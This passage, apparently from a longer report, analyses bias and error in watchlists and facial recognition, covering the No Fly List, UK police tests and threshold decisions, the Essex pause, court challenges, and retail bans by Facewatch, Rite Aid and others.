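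The watchlist also has a disparity as extreme as New York's. The Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, examined a leaked 2019 copy of the No Fly List and a related screening list, and estimated in 2023 that over 98 per cent of about 1.5 million entries were for Muslims. The estimate relies on names and covers entries rather than people, since the lists contain many aliases for the same person. Officials could again reply that the list reflects who is involved in the violence it is meant to prevent. That is harder to test than in New York because the reasons for most entries are secret. The list also left out some people who met the standard, because the FBI failed to nominate some of its own suspects.

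## Tests of police facial recognition and its watchlists

Facial recognition errors can harm people who are not on any watchlist, whereas errors in a gang database or terrorism watchlist usually harm people listed there. Police software compares every passer-by's face with every picture on a watchlist and sometimes flags a stranger who resembles someone on it. A disparity between groups can therefore come from who is on the list, how well the software tells faces apart, or where police set the threshold for a match. British authorities have paid for detailed tests of the software, and one led police chiefs to change a threshold. The authorities have published much less about who is on the lists.

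### Live and retrospective searches

In a live search, police point cameras at a street, often from a marked van, and load the software with a watchlist made for that search. If a passing face scores high enough against a picture on the list, the software raises an alert. An operator then compares the two pictures, and officers decide whether to approach the person. Essex Police say that their system takes less than a second to delete the biometric data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert.

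A retrospective search starts with a probe image, a picture of somebody the police can't name, such as a still from a shop camera or a doorbell. British officers can compare it with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The software returns a list of candidates for a trained operator and then an investigator to check. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence.

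A wrong live alert may lead officers to stop a passer-by who is not on any list, while a wrong retrospective match may make someone in the database a suspect because he looks like the person in the probe image.

Testers measure two rates. The recognition rate is how often the software finds people who are on the watchlist. The false positive rate is how often a search for someone not on the watchlist returns a match. Raising the threshold for a match lowers both rates.

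### The test of the national database

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, describes its test of the database's software, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers recruited 401 people, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody pictures, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. They then ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in the collection and 3,914 for people whose picture was not.

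With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The large disparities appeared when the right person was missing from the collection, so the software should have returned nobody.

| Group | False positives at threshold 0.7 | False positives at threshold 0.8 | Recognition rate at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 91.9% |
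| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white rate is so low that it probably comes from a single volunteer, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Black women accounted for nearly all of the false positives among Black people. Checking only race or only sex would have missed how much worse the software was for Black women than for anyone else.

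At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives in any group, but it missed 13 per cent of the Black people it should have found, 9 per cent of the white people and 2 per cent of the Asian people. Police had good reason to prefer this disparity to one in false positives, because a missed match doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion. But no threshold in the test worked equally well for every group.

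The percentages are a poor guide to real searches because the national database is about a hundred times the size of the test collection. A probe image is therefore compared with many more lookalikes, and at the same threshold the software should return wrong candidates more often than it did in the test.

Who is affected by those errors also depends on whose faces police search for. Most wrong candidates share the sex and ethnic group of the person in the probe image, so a force that searches mainly for young Black men will mainly bring young Black men under suspicion. The testers recalculated their results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the mix of probe images had matched national arrest figures. Black women's share of the wrong top candidates fell from 37 to 9 per cent, and the testers concluded that the choice of probe images can matter more than the software's bias.

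The same calculation shows how much disparity the software adds. Asian men made up about 7 per cent of the arrests but 27 per cent of the wrong top candidates, while white men made up 69 per cent of the arrests but 29 per cent of the wrong top candidates.

### A threshold that lasted about a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the government published the test. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey describe documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. The council ordered a higher threshold, which made the bias much smaller but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

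According to the documents, the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex. They also record a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and complaints that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited use. The forces argued that a search that returns no candidates can't solve a crime, and that officers check every candidate before acting.

The published figures count only searches that returned a possible match, so the fall from 56 to 14 per cent does not show how many of the lost matches were right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive and lost only about 7 per cent of correct matches. If real searches gave similar results, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong person. But the testers used clear photographs, and police often work with poor stills. A blurred picture of the right man may score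 no higher than a sharp picture of somebody else, so the forces may also have lost many good leads. They could have checked by taking solved cases in which the culprit's picture was in the database and counting how often the search returned it at each threshold.

The forces also argue that officers catch the errors, but this has not been tested either. The National Physical Laboratory left operators' checks out of its study. Doctors who reviewed the biased health-care scores corrected little of the bias, so having a human check is not evidence that it works. However, forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and by November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. That count leaves out people whom officers questioned and let go.

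The check has failed at least once with retrospective software, though not necessarily with the national system. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after the software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software would find the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. In the test, the recognition rate was 99.0 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4 per cent at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from the test, the setting was probably 0.8 or lower, where the gaps were wide.

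In December 2025, the Home Office announced that it had bought replacement software and planned to test it early in 2026. It had also asked the police inspectorate to examine the searches. A spokesperson described the new software as having no statistically significant bias, but in its own summary the Home Office says only that forces can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. The old software also had a less biased setting, but forces stopped using it within about a month. Better software reduces the drawbacks of such a setting, but someone still has to choose it and keep using it.

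### Two tests of the same live software

Essex Police use live facial recognition software made by Corsight, with a threshold of 55 on the software's own scale. Two teams tested the software and reached different conclusions.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused film of the same 401 volunteers, who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, about ten times each. The University of Cambridge team sent 188 actors past marked police vans during a real deployment in Chelmsford. The trial took place in February 2025, according to the force's own assessment.

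| | National Physical Laboratory | University of Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Film from bright summer days | Live cameras in Chelmsford |
| Recognition rate at threshold 55 | 89% | 50.7% |
| Black people's recognition rate minus white people's | 3 points | About 10 points |
| Was the gap statistically significant? | No | Yes |

Much of the difference in recognition rates probably comes from the conditions. The volunteers in the 2022 film had posed for a good picture on the same day, and the organisers had told them not to look down at their phones as they walked. Across the five summer days alone, the recognition rate varied from 84 to 93 per cent, slightly more than it varied between demographic groups. Real deployments in Essex seem closer to the Cambridge result. In Southend in October 2024, the live system correctly found four people on the watchlist. When the force later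 reran the film with the threshold lowered to 40, the system found four more people who appeared to be on it.

A low recognition rate can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and Black people's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white people's. If the software recognises about 90 per cent of people overall in good light, it will recognise 92 per cent of Black people and 88 per cent of white people. If it recognises half of people in poor light, it will recognise 55 per cent of Black people and 45 per cent of white people. Many more people score close to the threshold in poor light, so the same difference in scores decides more cases. These gaps of 4 and 10 points are close to those the teams found.

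The two results also conflict less than their labels suggest. The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a small test rarely produces significant differences. The 3-point gap it measured has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 7. (More of its Black volunteers attended on the day with the best conditions, which may have exaggerated the gap.) The laboratory's result is therefore weak evidence against the Cambridge finding.

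At a threshold of 55, the laboratory counted seven false alerts, from one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man, and judged the difference between groups not significant. At 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the difference became significant. At 45, the false positive rate was 3.5 per cent for Black volunteers and 0.1 per cent for white ones. The disparity almost certainly persists at 55, where false alerts are too rare to measure it.

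In Cambridge's trial, four of the six people whom the software misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the actors. If misidentification had nothing to do with ethnicity, four or more of the six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time. Three or more would be Black about 17 per cent of the time, so the finding depends on one person. The Cambridge researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's official review of the system, nevertheless summarises their results as showing no disparity in incorrect identifications.

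If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past the vans, the software will find about ten more of the Black people. All 200 are wanted, so the difference is a bias in favour of the white people, who are more likely to go unrecognised. A higher recognition rate would instead be an advantage for missing people whom police want to protect, since a match brings them help.

If the software gives Black faces higher scores whether or not the match is right, that would explain why it both recognised and misidentified Black people more often. A single threshold would then work like a lower threshold for Black people. However, Cognitec's software recognised Black people less often than white people at a threshold of 0.9. A police force therefore needs a more specific finding than "facial recognition is biased against Black people" to know what to fix.

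### The pause in Essex

In October 2024, the system in Southend caused officers to approach the wrong person, because somebody had loaded a thumbnail instead of the original picture. The force arranged for the software to reject pictures below a certain quality. In August 2025 there were three more false alerts in nine days. Jennings, a detective superintendent, lists them:

- On 18 August, the watchlist picture was only 1.9 kilobytes, and the software should have rejected it.
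- On 23 August, the picture was of reasonable quality and the score was 55.19, just over the threshold.
- On 26 August, the picture was a large side view of a missing child, and the score was 75.46.

The force stopped using the cameras on the day of the third alert. It later gave the Cambridge findings as the reason, and the equality assessment mentions both the findings and the alert. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, published an audit.

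The third alert suggests that the laboratory results cannot guarantee that a threshold of 63 will prevent false alerts, although the tests produced none above a score of 61. The laboratory used front-facing pictures in the style of custody photographs, but a force looking for a missing child has to use whatever pictures the family can supply. On its web page, Essex Police blames all four false alerts on poor-quality pictures. That is hard to reconcile with the assessment's description of a picture more than twice the recommended file size, unless poor quality includes the angle of the face.

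Before resuming, the force had to choose between conflicting expert advice on the threshold. The Cambridge team thought the force could safely lower it. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, used the laboratory's figures and advised against going above 55, or below 50 without an exceptional need. He said lowering it to 51 would find another 1.7 per cent of people, but that this did not necessarily justify 0.23 per cent more false alarms.

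Each view makes sense given the test behind it. When the software already finds 89 per cent of people, lowering the threshold can't add many more, but when it finds half, lowering the threshold might add a lot. Taylor's 0.23 per cent also appears to come from the test list of 180,000 pictures, which is about 90 times longer than the lists Essex uses. On a list of 2,000, the equivalent would be about one extra false alert for every 39,000 faces.

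The argument for caution is that the extra alerts would affect some groups more than others. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 2,000, the laboratory's figures imply a false alert for about one in 3,400 Black women who walk past, and almost none for white people.

Essex Police kept the threshold at 55. Its *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the supplier had improved the software to reduce the disparity, and that the force's own records showed no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. Records of past alerts are a weak test, though, because they can't show whom the cameras missed.

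Jennings signed the equality assessment as its author and its owner, and is also the authorising officer, the role that sets the threshold. That does not make his assessment wrong, but it means that the public document on the system's fairness comes from the officer responsible for using it. (In fairness to the force, it had commissioned both outside studies and published them.)

Essex's figures on false alerts are inconsistent. The equality assessment reports four in about 2.6 million faces, or one in 650,000. The force's web page reports the same four alerts and 76 deployments but only "more than 108,000" faces, or about one in 27,000. The larger total is more plausible, because a single deployment in Southend scanned 39,401 faces. The page also says that the chance of a false alert is below 0.2 per cent, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000, but 0.2 per cent is one in 500.

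If the larger total is right, the system made far fewer errors on the street than the 45 or so expected from the laboratory's rate. The laboratory's estimate depended on three people. The population of Essex is mostly white, and white people had no false alerts at that threshold in the test.

By June 2026 Essex Police was deploying the cameras again, with watchlists of about 2,000 people. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) covers 22 deployments, in which cameras scanned more than 353,000 faces. The deployments led to 173 alerts, 143 approaches by officers and 57 arrests, with no reported false positives. The vans were in Basildon and Southend in October, according to Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026). One entry on the force's page records an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alerts. Officers may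 have stopped someone other than the person the software picked out, an error that no test of the software would reveal.

### How a list affects people who are not on it

Each picture added to a watchlist is another chance for a passer-by to be mistaken for someone on it. As long as errors are rare, the false positive rate grows in proportion to the length of the list. At a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory measured a rate of 0.17 per cent with 180,000 pictures. From that it calculated rates of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. If 30,000 people walked past in a day, the list of 18,000 would produce about five false alerts, and the list of 1,800 would produce about one every two days.

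Whether the same software counts as fair can therefore depend on the length of the watchlist. The College of Policing, which issues national guidance, suggests that forces keep false alerts below 1 in 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50, the false alert rate for Black women would be about 1 in 3,700 with a list of 1,800 and about 1 in 370 with a list of 18,000, so the laboratory rated the software equitable with the short list but not with the long one.

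The risk of a false alert depends on the make-up of a watchlist as well as its length. Suppose that the software confuses only people of the same ethnic group, and does so in one in every million comparisons between them. Police load a list of 10,000 people, of whom 13 per cent belong to a certain group. When a woman from that group who is not on the list walks past, 1,300 comparisons could produce a false alert, so her risk is 0.13 per cent. If the group's share of the list rises to 40 per cent, while the software, the threshold and the length of the list stay the same, there are 4,000 such comparisons and her risk is 0.4 per cent.

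Bias in choosing whom to list therefore also affects people who are not on the watchlist. If officers arrest or record one group too readily, they raise the risk of a false alert for everyone else in that group. Nearly all the false alerts from a watchlist drawn from New York's gang database, for instance, would be for Black and Hispanic passers-by.

The example also shows why a test of the software can't establish which group is worse off. If everyone else in the example belongs to a single group, each of them has a risk of 0.87 per cent with the first list and 0.6 per cent with the second. If the software makes three times as many errors per comparison among the smaller group, its members' risk is 0.39 per cent with the first list, less than half the majority's, and 1.2 per cent with the second, double the majority's. The laboratory's collection was one-third Black, one-third Asian and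 one-third white, with as many women as men. That mix is good for comparing errors between groups, but a force can't learn much from it about the false alerts to expect on its own streets. About 85 per cent of the arrests in the laboratory's figures were of men. If watchlists have a similar share of men, Black women will have fewer false alerts than the test suggests, and men will have more.

A force would have to know the personal characteristics of the people on its watchlists to tell which case applies. Essex Police do not routinely collect that information because, they say, they choose people from crime data and intelligence, not by personal characteristics. This answers the charge that officers pick people by race, but not the possibility that the crime data already contain a disparity, as the arrest records behind risk scores do.

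The force makes an exception for one-off studies, and the Cambridge project included one on who appears on watchlists. But officers make a new list for every deployment and delete it within 24 hours, so a study of last year's lists may not describe this year's, and auditors cannot check a list once it is deleted. Deletion protects the privacy of the people listed, but keeping only the totals by age, sex and ethnicity would protect it almost as well.

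The Information Commissioner's Office has asked all police forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of watchlists, as Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports. The regulator warned that without such checks there was "a real risk of unfairness", according to Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026).

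The rules on who may go on a watchlist are public. In Essex, a list may include people wanted by the courts, suspects, people who would be breaking bail conditions or a court order by being in the area, missing people at increased risk, and people who present a risk of harm to themselves or others. The last category leaves officers the most room for judgment, because they have to decide what counts as a risk. For less serious offences, officers usually limit the list to people from the town where the cameras are.

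Children can be on the lists too. The age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, so police may hold custody pictures of children that young. Jennings writes that children under 13 are generally not on a list unless there is a significant threat or risk, as with a missing child, because their faces change quickly and the software is significantly less reliable for them. The youngest volunteers in the laboratory's tests were 12, so the tests did not measure how often the software mistakes a younger child for somebody else. The force has not published how many children its lists contain.

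### What the courts and the law require

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, in a case brought by a Cardiff resident, Ed Bridges. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. Police forces then wrote more detailed policies and commissioned the tests described here.

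Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged one of those policies, which London's Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, had been stopped in central London after the software mistook him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

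His case shows a gap in the accuracy tests, whose volunteers are mostly unrelated to one another. The laboratory had one pair of identical twins and left the comparisons between them out of its false positive rate for the national database. The software never mistook one twin for the other, but their scores were as high as those for two pictures of the same person. The software is much more likely to falsely match someone to a brother than to a stranger, and when a watchlist is limited to local people, their brothers, sisters and cousins are more likely to walk past the cameras. If police list one group more than another, the relatives of people in that group also face more of this risk.

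In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the claimants argued that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy still left officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom they could use the cameras, according to Local Government Lawyer. The High Court rejected the claim on 21 April 2026, holding that the policy complied with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

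The judges had to decide whether the written policy was clear and predictable enough to limit what officers do. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow question left other significant ones unanswered. One is whether officers use their remaining discretion evenly. The claimants' team had raised the concern that police would put the cameras mainly in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges considered that the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted" (quoted in *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*). A court can only assess the evidence the parties bring, and that evidence is harder to gather when forces don't record who is on their watchlists.

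For now, forces in England and Wales use facial recognition under their general powers, limited by human rights, data-protection and equality law and by the College of Policing's guidance. The equality duty requires them to consider the effects on different groups. But Jennings notes that when Essex chose its supplier, there was no nationally agreed standard for live systems, and each force had to make its own enquiries about bias.

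Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition is growing. In January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that the number of vans would increase to 50. In October, Suffolk police planned to take borrowed equipment to three town centres, after scanning 80,000 faces and making four arrests in August. By November the policing minister was promising new laws on the cameras, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

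## Shop bans: regulators' findings and individual cases

A police watchlist usually contains people whom a court, an officer or a worried family wants to find. A person can end up on a shop's list because a guard thinks they left without paying. Guards have a great deal of discretion here, and hardly anyone outside the company checks how they use it.

### How a shop ban works

In Facewatch's system, a ban takes five steps:

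1. A member of staff sends Facewatch a picture of a suspect and an account of the incident, and confirms that the account is accurate.
2. Facewatch's moderators review the security footage and witness statements, according to GB News, and add the person to the watchlist.
3. The entry may go to other shops, including shops that belong to other companies.
4. When a camera at one of those shops matches the person's face, staff get an alert.
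5. A trained member of staff is supposed to check the match before anyone asks the person to leave.

None of these steps requires a conviction. Big Brother Watch objects that entries have no criminal threshold and that Facewatch receives no information from the police.

Retailers can reply that convictions are too rare to be much use. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body, estimates that shops suffer almost 5.5 million thefts a year, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026). Facewatch reports 516,971 recorded shoplifting offences in England and Wales. The two figures may cover different places and periods, but they suggest that police record about one theft in ten, and only some recorded thefts lead to a conviction.

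An entry may soon have wider effects. Facewatch's planned police alerts are for the "most serious offenders", according to Stan. The company intended to launch them this autumn. Tesco, which also searches recorded footage, is adopting the crime intelligence platform Auror, according to Big Brother Watch.

An innocent shopper can end up outside the door because of three different errors:

- A wrong entry, in which staff list somebody who did nothing wrong and the software then recognises that person correctly.
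- A wrong match, in which the software confuses a shopper with somebody on the list.
- A wrong response, in which the software is right but staff approach the wrong person.

### The complaint against Rite Aid

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the drugstore chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The company agreed to settle at the same time, so no court tested the allegations. Rite Aid said that it fundamentally disagreed with them, and that it had only run a pilot in a limited number of shops, which ended before the investigation began.

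According to the complaint, Rite Aid told its store security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were of poor quality because they came from security cameras, employees' phones or news stories. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to an employee's phone. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

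The pressure to enrol people could have caused wrong entries, since staff had a reason to list anybody they suspected. It would also have caused wrong matches, since longer lists and blurred pictures both produce more of them.

The best evidence of false matches is that some pictures set off alerts in more places than one person could have visited. In one five-day period, the system sent over 900 alerts from more than 130 shops between New York and Seattle, all for one picture. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture, which set off more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, nearly 5 per cent of all the alerts in that time. Ninety-nine per cent of the alerts for that picture came from the Los Angeles area. The FTC says there were thousands of false matches in all, but that Rite Aid didn't track them, so nobody can calculate a reliable error rate.

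The FTC also alleged that the software was more likely to produce false matches in shops where the largest group of local residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. The police tests give good reason to suspect the software, since they found more false matches for Black and Asian people at some thresholds. But the FTC compared neighbourhoods, so its comparison can't show how much of the difference came from faults in the software, worse pictures or a list on which some groups were over-represented.

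The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them. If Rite Aid used such a system again, it would have to tell people in writing when it put them on a list or acted against them, and investigate their complaints. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when the FTC announced the order, which still needed court approval. The company went bankrupt again in 2025 and closed its last shops that October.

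### Finding the error in British cases

Newspapers usually report British cases as failures of facial recognition, and the companies usually call them human error. When sorted by the step that failed, the cases are more mixed than either account suggests.

| Shopper | What is known | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Danielle Horan, Home Bargains, 2025 | She had paid for the goods that staff accused her of stealing | Entry |
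| Woman aged 64, Home Bargains, 2025 | She denies stealing paracetamol worth less than £1 | Entry, if she is right |
| Byron Long, B&M, 2025 | Footage showed him paying | Entry |
| "Sara", aged 19, Home Bargains, 2024 | Facewatch reportedly admitted mistaken identity | Probably match |
| Warren Rajah, Sainsbury's, 2026 | He was not on the list | Response |
| Matt Arnold, Sainsbury's, 2026 | Facewatch said that the alert was correct and staff mishandled it | Probably response |
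| Unnamed woman, Sports Direct, 2026 | The record said that she had stolen shoes a year earlier | Entry or match |
| Lavinia McIntyre, Budgens, 2026 | Staff wrongly identified her as a shoplifter | Unclear |

Horan's case is the clearest example of a wrong entry. Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter* reports that the manager of a shop in Salford told her to leave on 24 May 2025. When she later went to another branch in Manchester with her 81-year-old mother, staff surrounded her at the door. After repeated emails to both companies, she learned that somebody had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll on 8 May. Her bank records showed she had paid for it.

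Facewatch said there had been "no error whatsoever" in its facial recognition, which seems true, because the software recognised Horan correctly. But the system still made the shop's mistake worse, because without a shared list, staff at the second branch would have had no reason to stop her. More accurate software would only have made them more likely to do so.

Long's case was similar. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the false entry. The company told Long that authorised users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit. This makes the shop responsible for the entry, but it doesn't give the company an independent way to find out whether the customer paid. The moderators' review did not prevent the entry for Horan, or the one for Long if they reviewed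 it. A clip of somebody putting goods in a bag may not show whether that person paid at the till.

A worse possibility is that staff sometimes know an entry is false. In May, Big Brother Watch publicised a former security guard's allegation that shops using Facewatch had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". This is one person's account and does not show how common the practice is. But it would be easy to do, because the accuser also chooses much of the evidence.

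Sara's case is the most likely to be a wrong match. Staff searched her bag and threw her out, and she was then banned from every shop using the system, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Woman Mistaken As Shoplifter By Facewatch*. She sued both companies. "Mistaken identity" most naturally means that the software took her for somebody else, but it could also mean that a shop attached the wrong person's picture to a theft.

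Facewatch could confirm from its own records that there were no incidents or alerts associated with Rajah. But he first had to send the company his photograph and a picture of his passport, according to Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*. Facewatch said that the law requires it to verify people's identity before telling them what data it holds on them. This sensibly protects against strangers asking about other people, but it meant that a man who had never been on the list had to hand over more personal data than the cameras had collected.

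Arnold was at a self-checkout in East Dulwich on 6 August, waiting for approval to buy alcohol, when managers told him he could not shop there because of an incident earlier in the week. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports Facewatch's explanation that the shop had received a correct alert but made a human error in how it "handled and communicated" the alert. The alert was probably about someone else, as in Rajah's case, but neither company confirmed this in its statement.

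The cause of the error is harder to determine in the remaining cases. Staff may have wrongly listed the woman in Sports Direct if she had bought shoes there a year earlier, or the software may have matched her with the real thief if she had not been there. Big Brother Watch does not say which. Its summary of McIntyre's case says that the shop used the technology but does not explain why staff took the former police officer for a thief. In TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'*, staff at a Budgens accused a customer of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, when she and her husband had not visited for months. A wrong match or response is more likely in that case, because she had made no visit that week for staff to misjudge.

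### What 99.98 per cent accuracy leaves out

Sainsbury's says the system is 99.98 per cent accurate, and Facewatch has said auditors confirmed 99.99 per cent precision. In their statements to Asian Trader, the companies don't explain what total these percentages are calculated from.

"Precision" normally means the share of alerts in which the software has matched the right person. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that Facewatch sent 49,372 alerts in October 2025. If 99.98 per cent of them were correct matches, about ten were wrong that month. (Arnold took the claim to mean an error rate of 0.2 per cent, which is ten times too high.)

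An accuracy claim is much weaker if its percentage refers to everybody the cameras scanned rather than to the alerts. In 2024 Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tried live facial recognition in 25 shops. The country's Privacy Commissioner reported that the cameras made about 226 million scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches. The other 534 were only 0.0002 per cent of the scans, so the system could be described as more than 99.999 per cent accurate, although staff did not confirm almost a third of its alerts. Some of those alerts may have been correct, if the person left before staff could check.

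Neither version of the figure covers wrong entries or wrong responses. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts and matches every face correctly. Thirty of the alerts are for people whom shops listed by mistake, as happened to Horan, and in ten others staff throw out the wrong customer. The matching is 100 per cent accurate, but staff have thrown out 40 innocent people. Horan's two ejections would count as successes in an accuracy test.

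Human checks have a similar limit. Sainsbury's says that a trained manager reviews every match, and a manager who compares two pictures may notice that they show different people. In Horan's case, both pictures showed her, so there was no wrong match to notice. Rajah's photograph was not in the comparison, and staff made the mistake when they went to find the man in the alert.

### Regulators' decisions

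After an investigation, the ICO told Facewatch in February 2022 that it had broken several parts of data-protection law. The breaches concerned fairness, limits on what companies may use data for and how long they may keep it, extra protection for biometric and criminal-offence data, and the rights of children. The regulator accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim, but found that Facewatch had failed to balance that aim against the rights of the people it scanned and listed.

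In March 2023 the ICO (2023) closed the case without penalty because Facewatch had made or promised changes. Those changes are blacked out in the published letter. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* mentions more signs, information about a smaller pool of offenders, and fewer alerts, citing an ICO official's comments to the New York Times. By October 2025, alerts were rising by 75 per cent a year. Some of the growth may come from new shops, so it doesn't prove that Facewatch broke its promises.

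In the letter, the ICO warned that further incidents could lead it to reopen the matter. In February 2026 it confirmed to Long that it was seeking information from both B&M and Facewatch. This investigation may be more useful than the first for examining wrong watchlist entries, because it began with one. The breaches in the 2022 letter mostly concern whether the company had a lawful reason to collect and keep the data, and a shop with a lawful reason to run a watchlist can still add the wrong person to it.

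In July 2026, the ICO advised small retailers that facial recognition in public places must meet "a high bar". Wiggin's *Personal data and preventing crime* explains that a shop must be able to show that it needs the technology to prevent crime and has considered less intrusive methods. Big Brother Watch wants the government to ban facial recognition in shops.

New Zealand's regulator looked at a narrower system. In the Foodstuffs trial, staff could list people only for seriously harmful behaviour, mainly violence, and could not list anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. The shops did not share their lists, and two trained staff members had to confirm each match. In June 2025 the Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with privacy law but said the technology needed improving before wider use. An independent evaluation estimated that the trial had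 cut serious harmful behaviour by 16 per cent.

The rules would probably have kept Horan off the list, because she was accused of a small theft. If staff at one shop had listed her anyway, the ban would not have applied at other branches. But two checks did not prevent a mistake in Rotorua, where supermarket staff mistook Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, for a banned shopper and confronted her. The company attributed the mistake to human error.

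Australia's regulator took a stricter view. In November 2024, the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings, a hardware chain, had broken the law by scanning customers in 63 shops between 2018 and 2021 without their consent. Bunnings had suspended the system while the regulator investigated. In February 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal partly overruled the commissioner, deciding that Bunnings had been entitled to scan customers to fight serious crime and protect its staff, but had not informed them properly. The commissioner had also ruled against Kmart in September 2025 for scanning everyone in 28 shops to catch people making fraudulent refund claims, which is a weaker reason for scanning than preventing violence.

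In both countries, the regulators' decisions depended heavily on the systems' purpose and safeguards. A narrow purpose can also reduce wrong entries, because it is easier to tell that someone punched a cashier than that they failed to pay for paracetamol.

### The retailers' evidence

The British Retail Consortium estimates that there are 43,000 violent incidents against shop staff each year, or nearly 120 a day. Facewatch cites more than 2,000 incidents a day, but its figure counts abuse as well as violence. Till staff have a strong claim to protection from a customer who attacked a colleague last week, and guards can't memorise every face.

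Sainsbury's says that its trials reduced logged incidents of theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour by 46 per cent, and that 92 per cent of offenders did not come back. It had cameras in 55 shops when it announced plans to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. The published claims don't include a comparison between the trial shops and similar shops that had no cameras. If Sainsbury's chose shops with unusually bad recent trouble, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

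The New Zealand trial compared shops with and without cameras, so its 16 per cent figure is better evidence of the technology's effect. But the trial measured only serious behaviour, and a system that also bans petty thieves might prevent more incidents in total.

The 92 per cent figure may also include innocent people who stayed away because staff humiliated them. A company that still believes the accusation would count them as offenders who didn't return. Long told reporters that he had not been back to the B&M shop since.

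Facewatch also cites public support from a YouGov survey it commissioned. Of 2,133 adults, 69.5 per cent supported facial recognition to identify repeat offenders and protect shop workers, and 67 per cent supported systems that keep only the images of known offenders. Respondents were therefore judging a list without wrong entries, and might have answered differently about one that included Horan.

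### How often errors happen, and to whom

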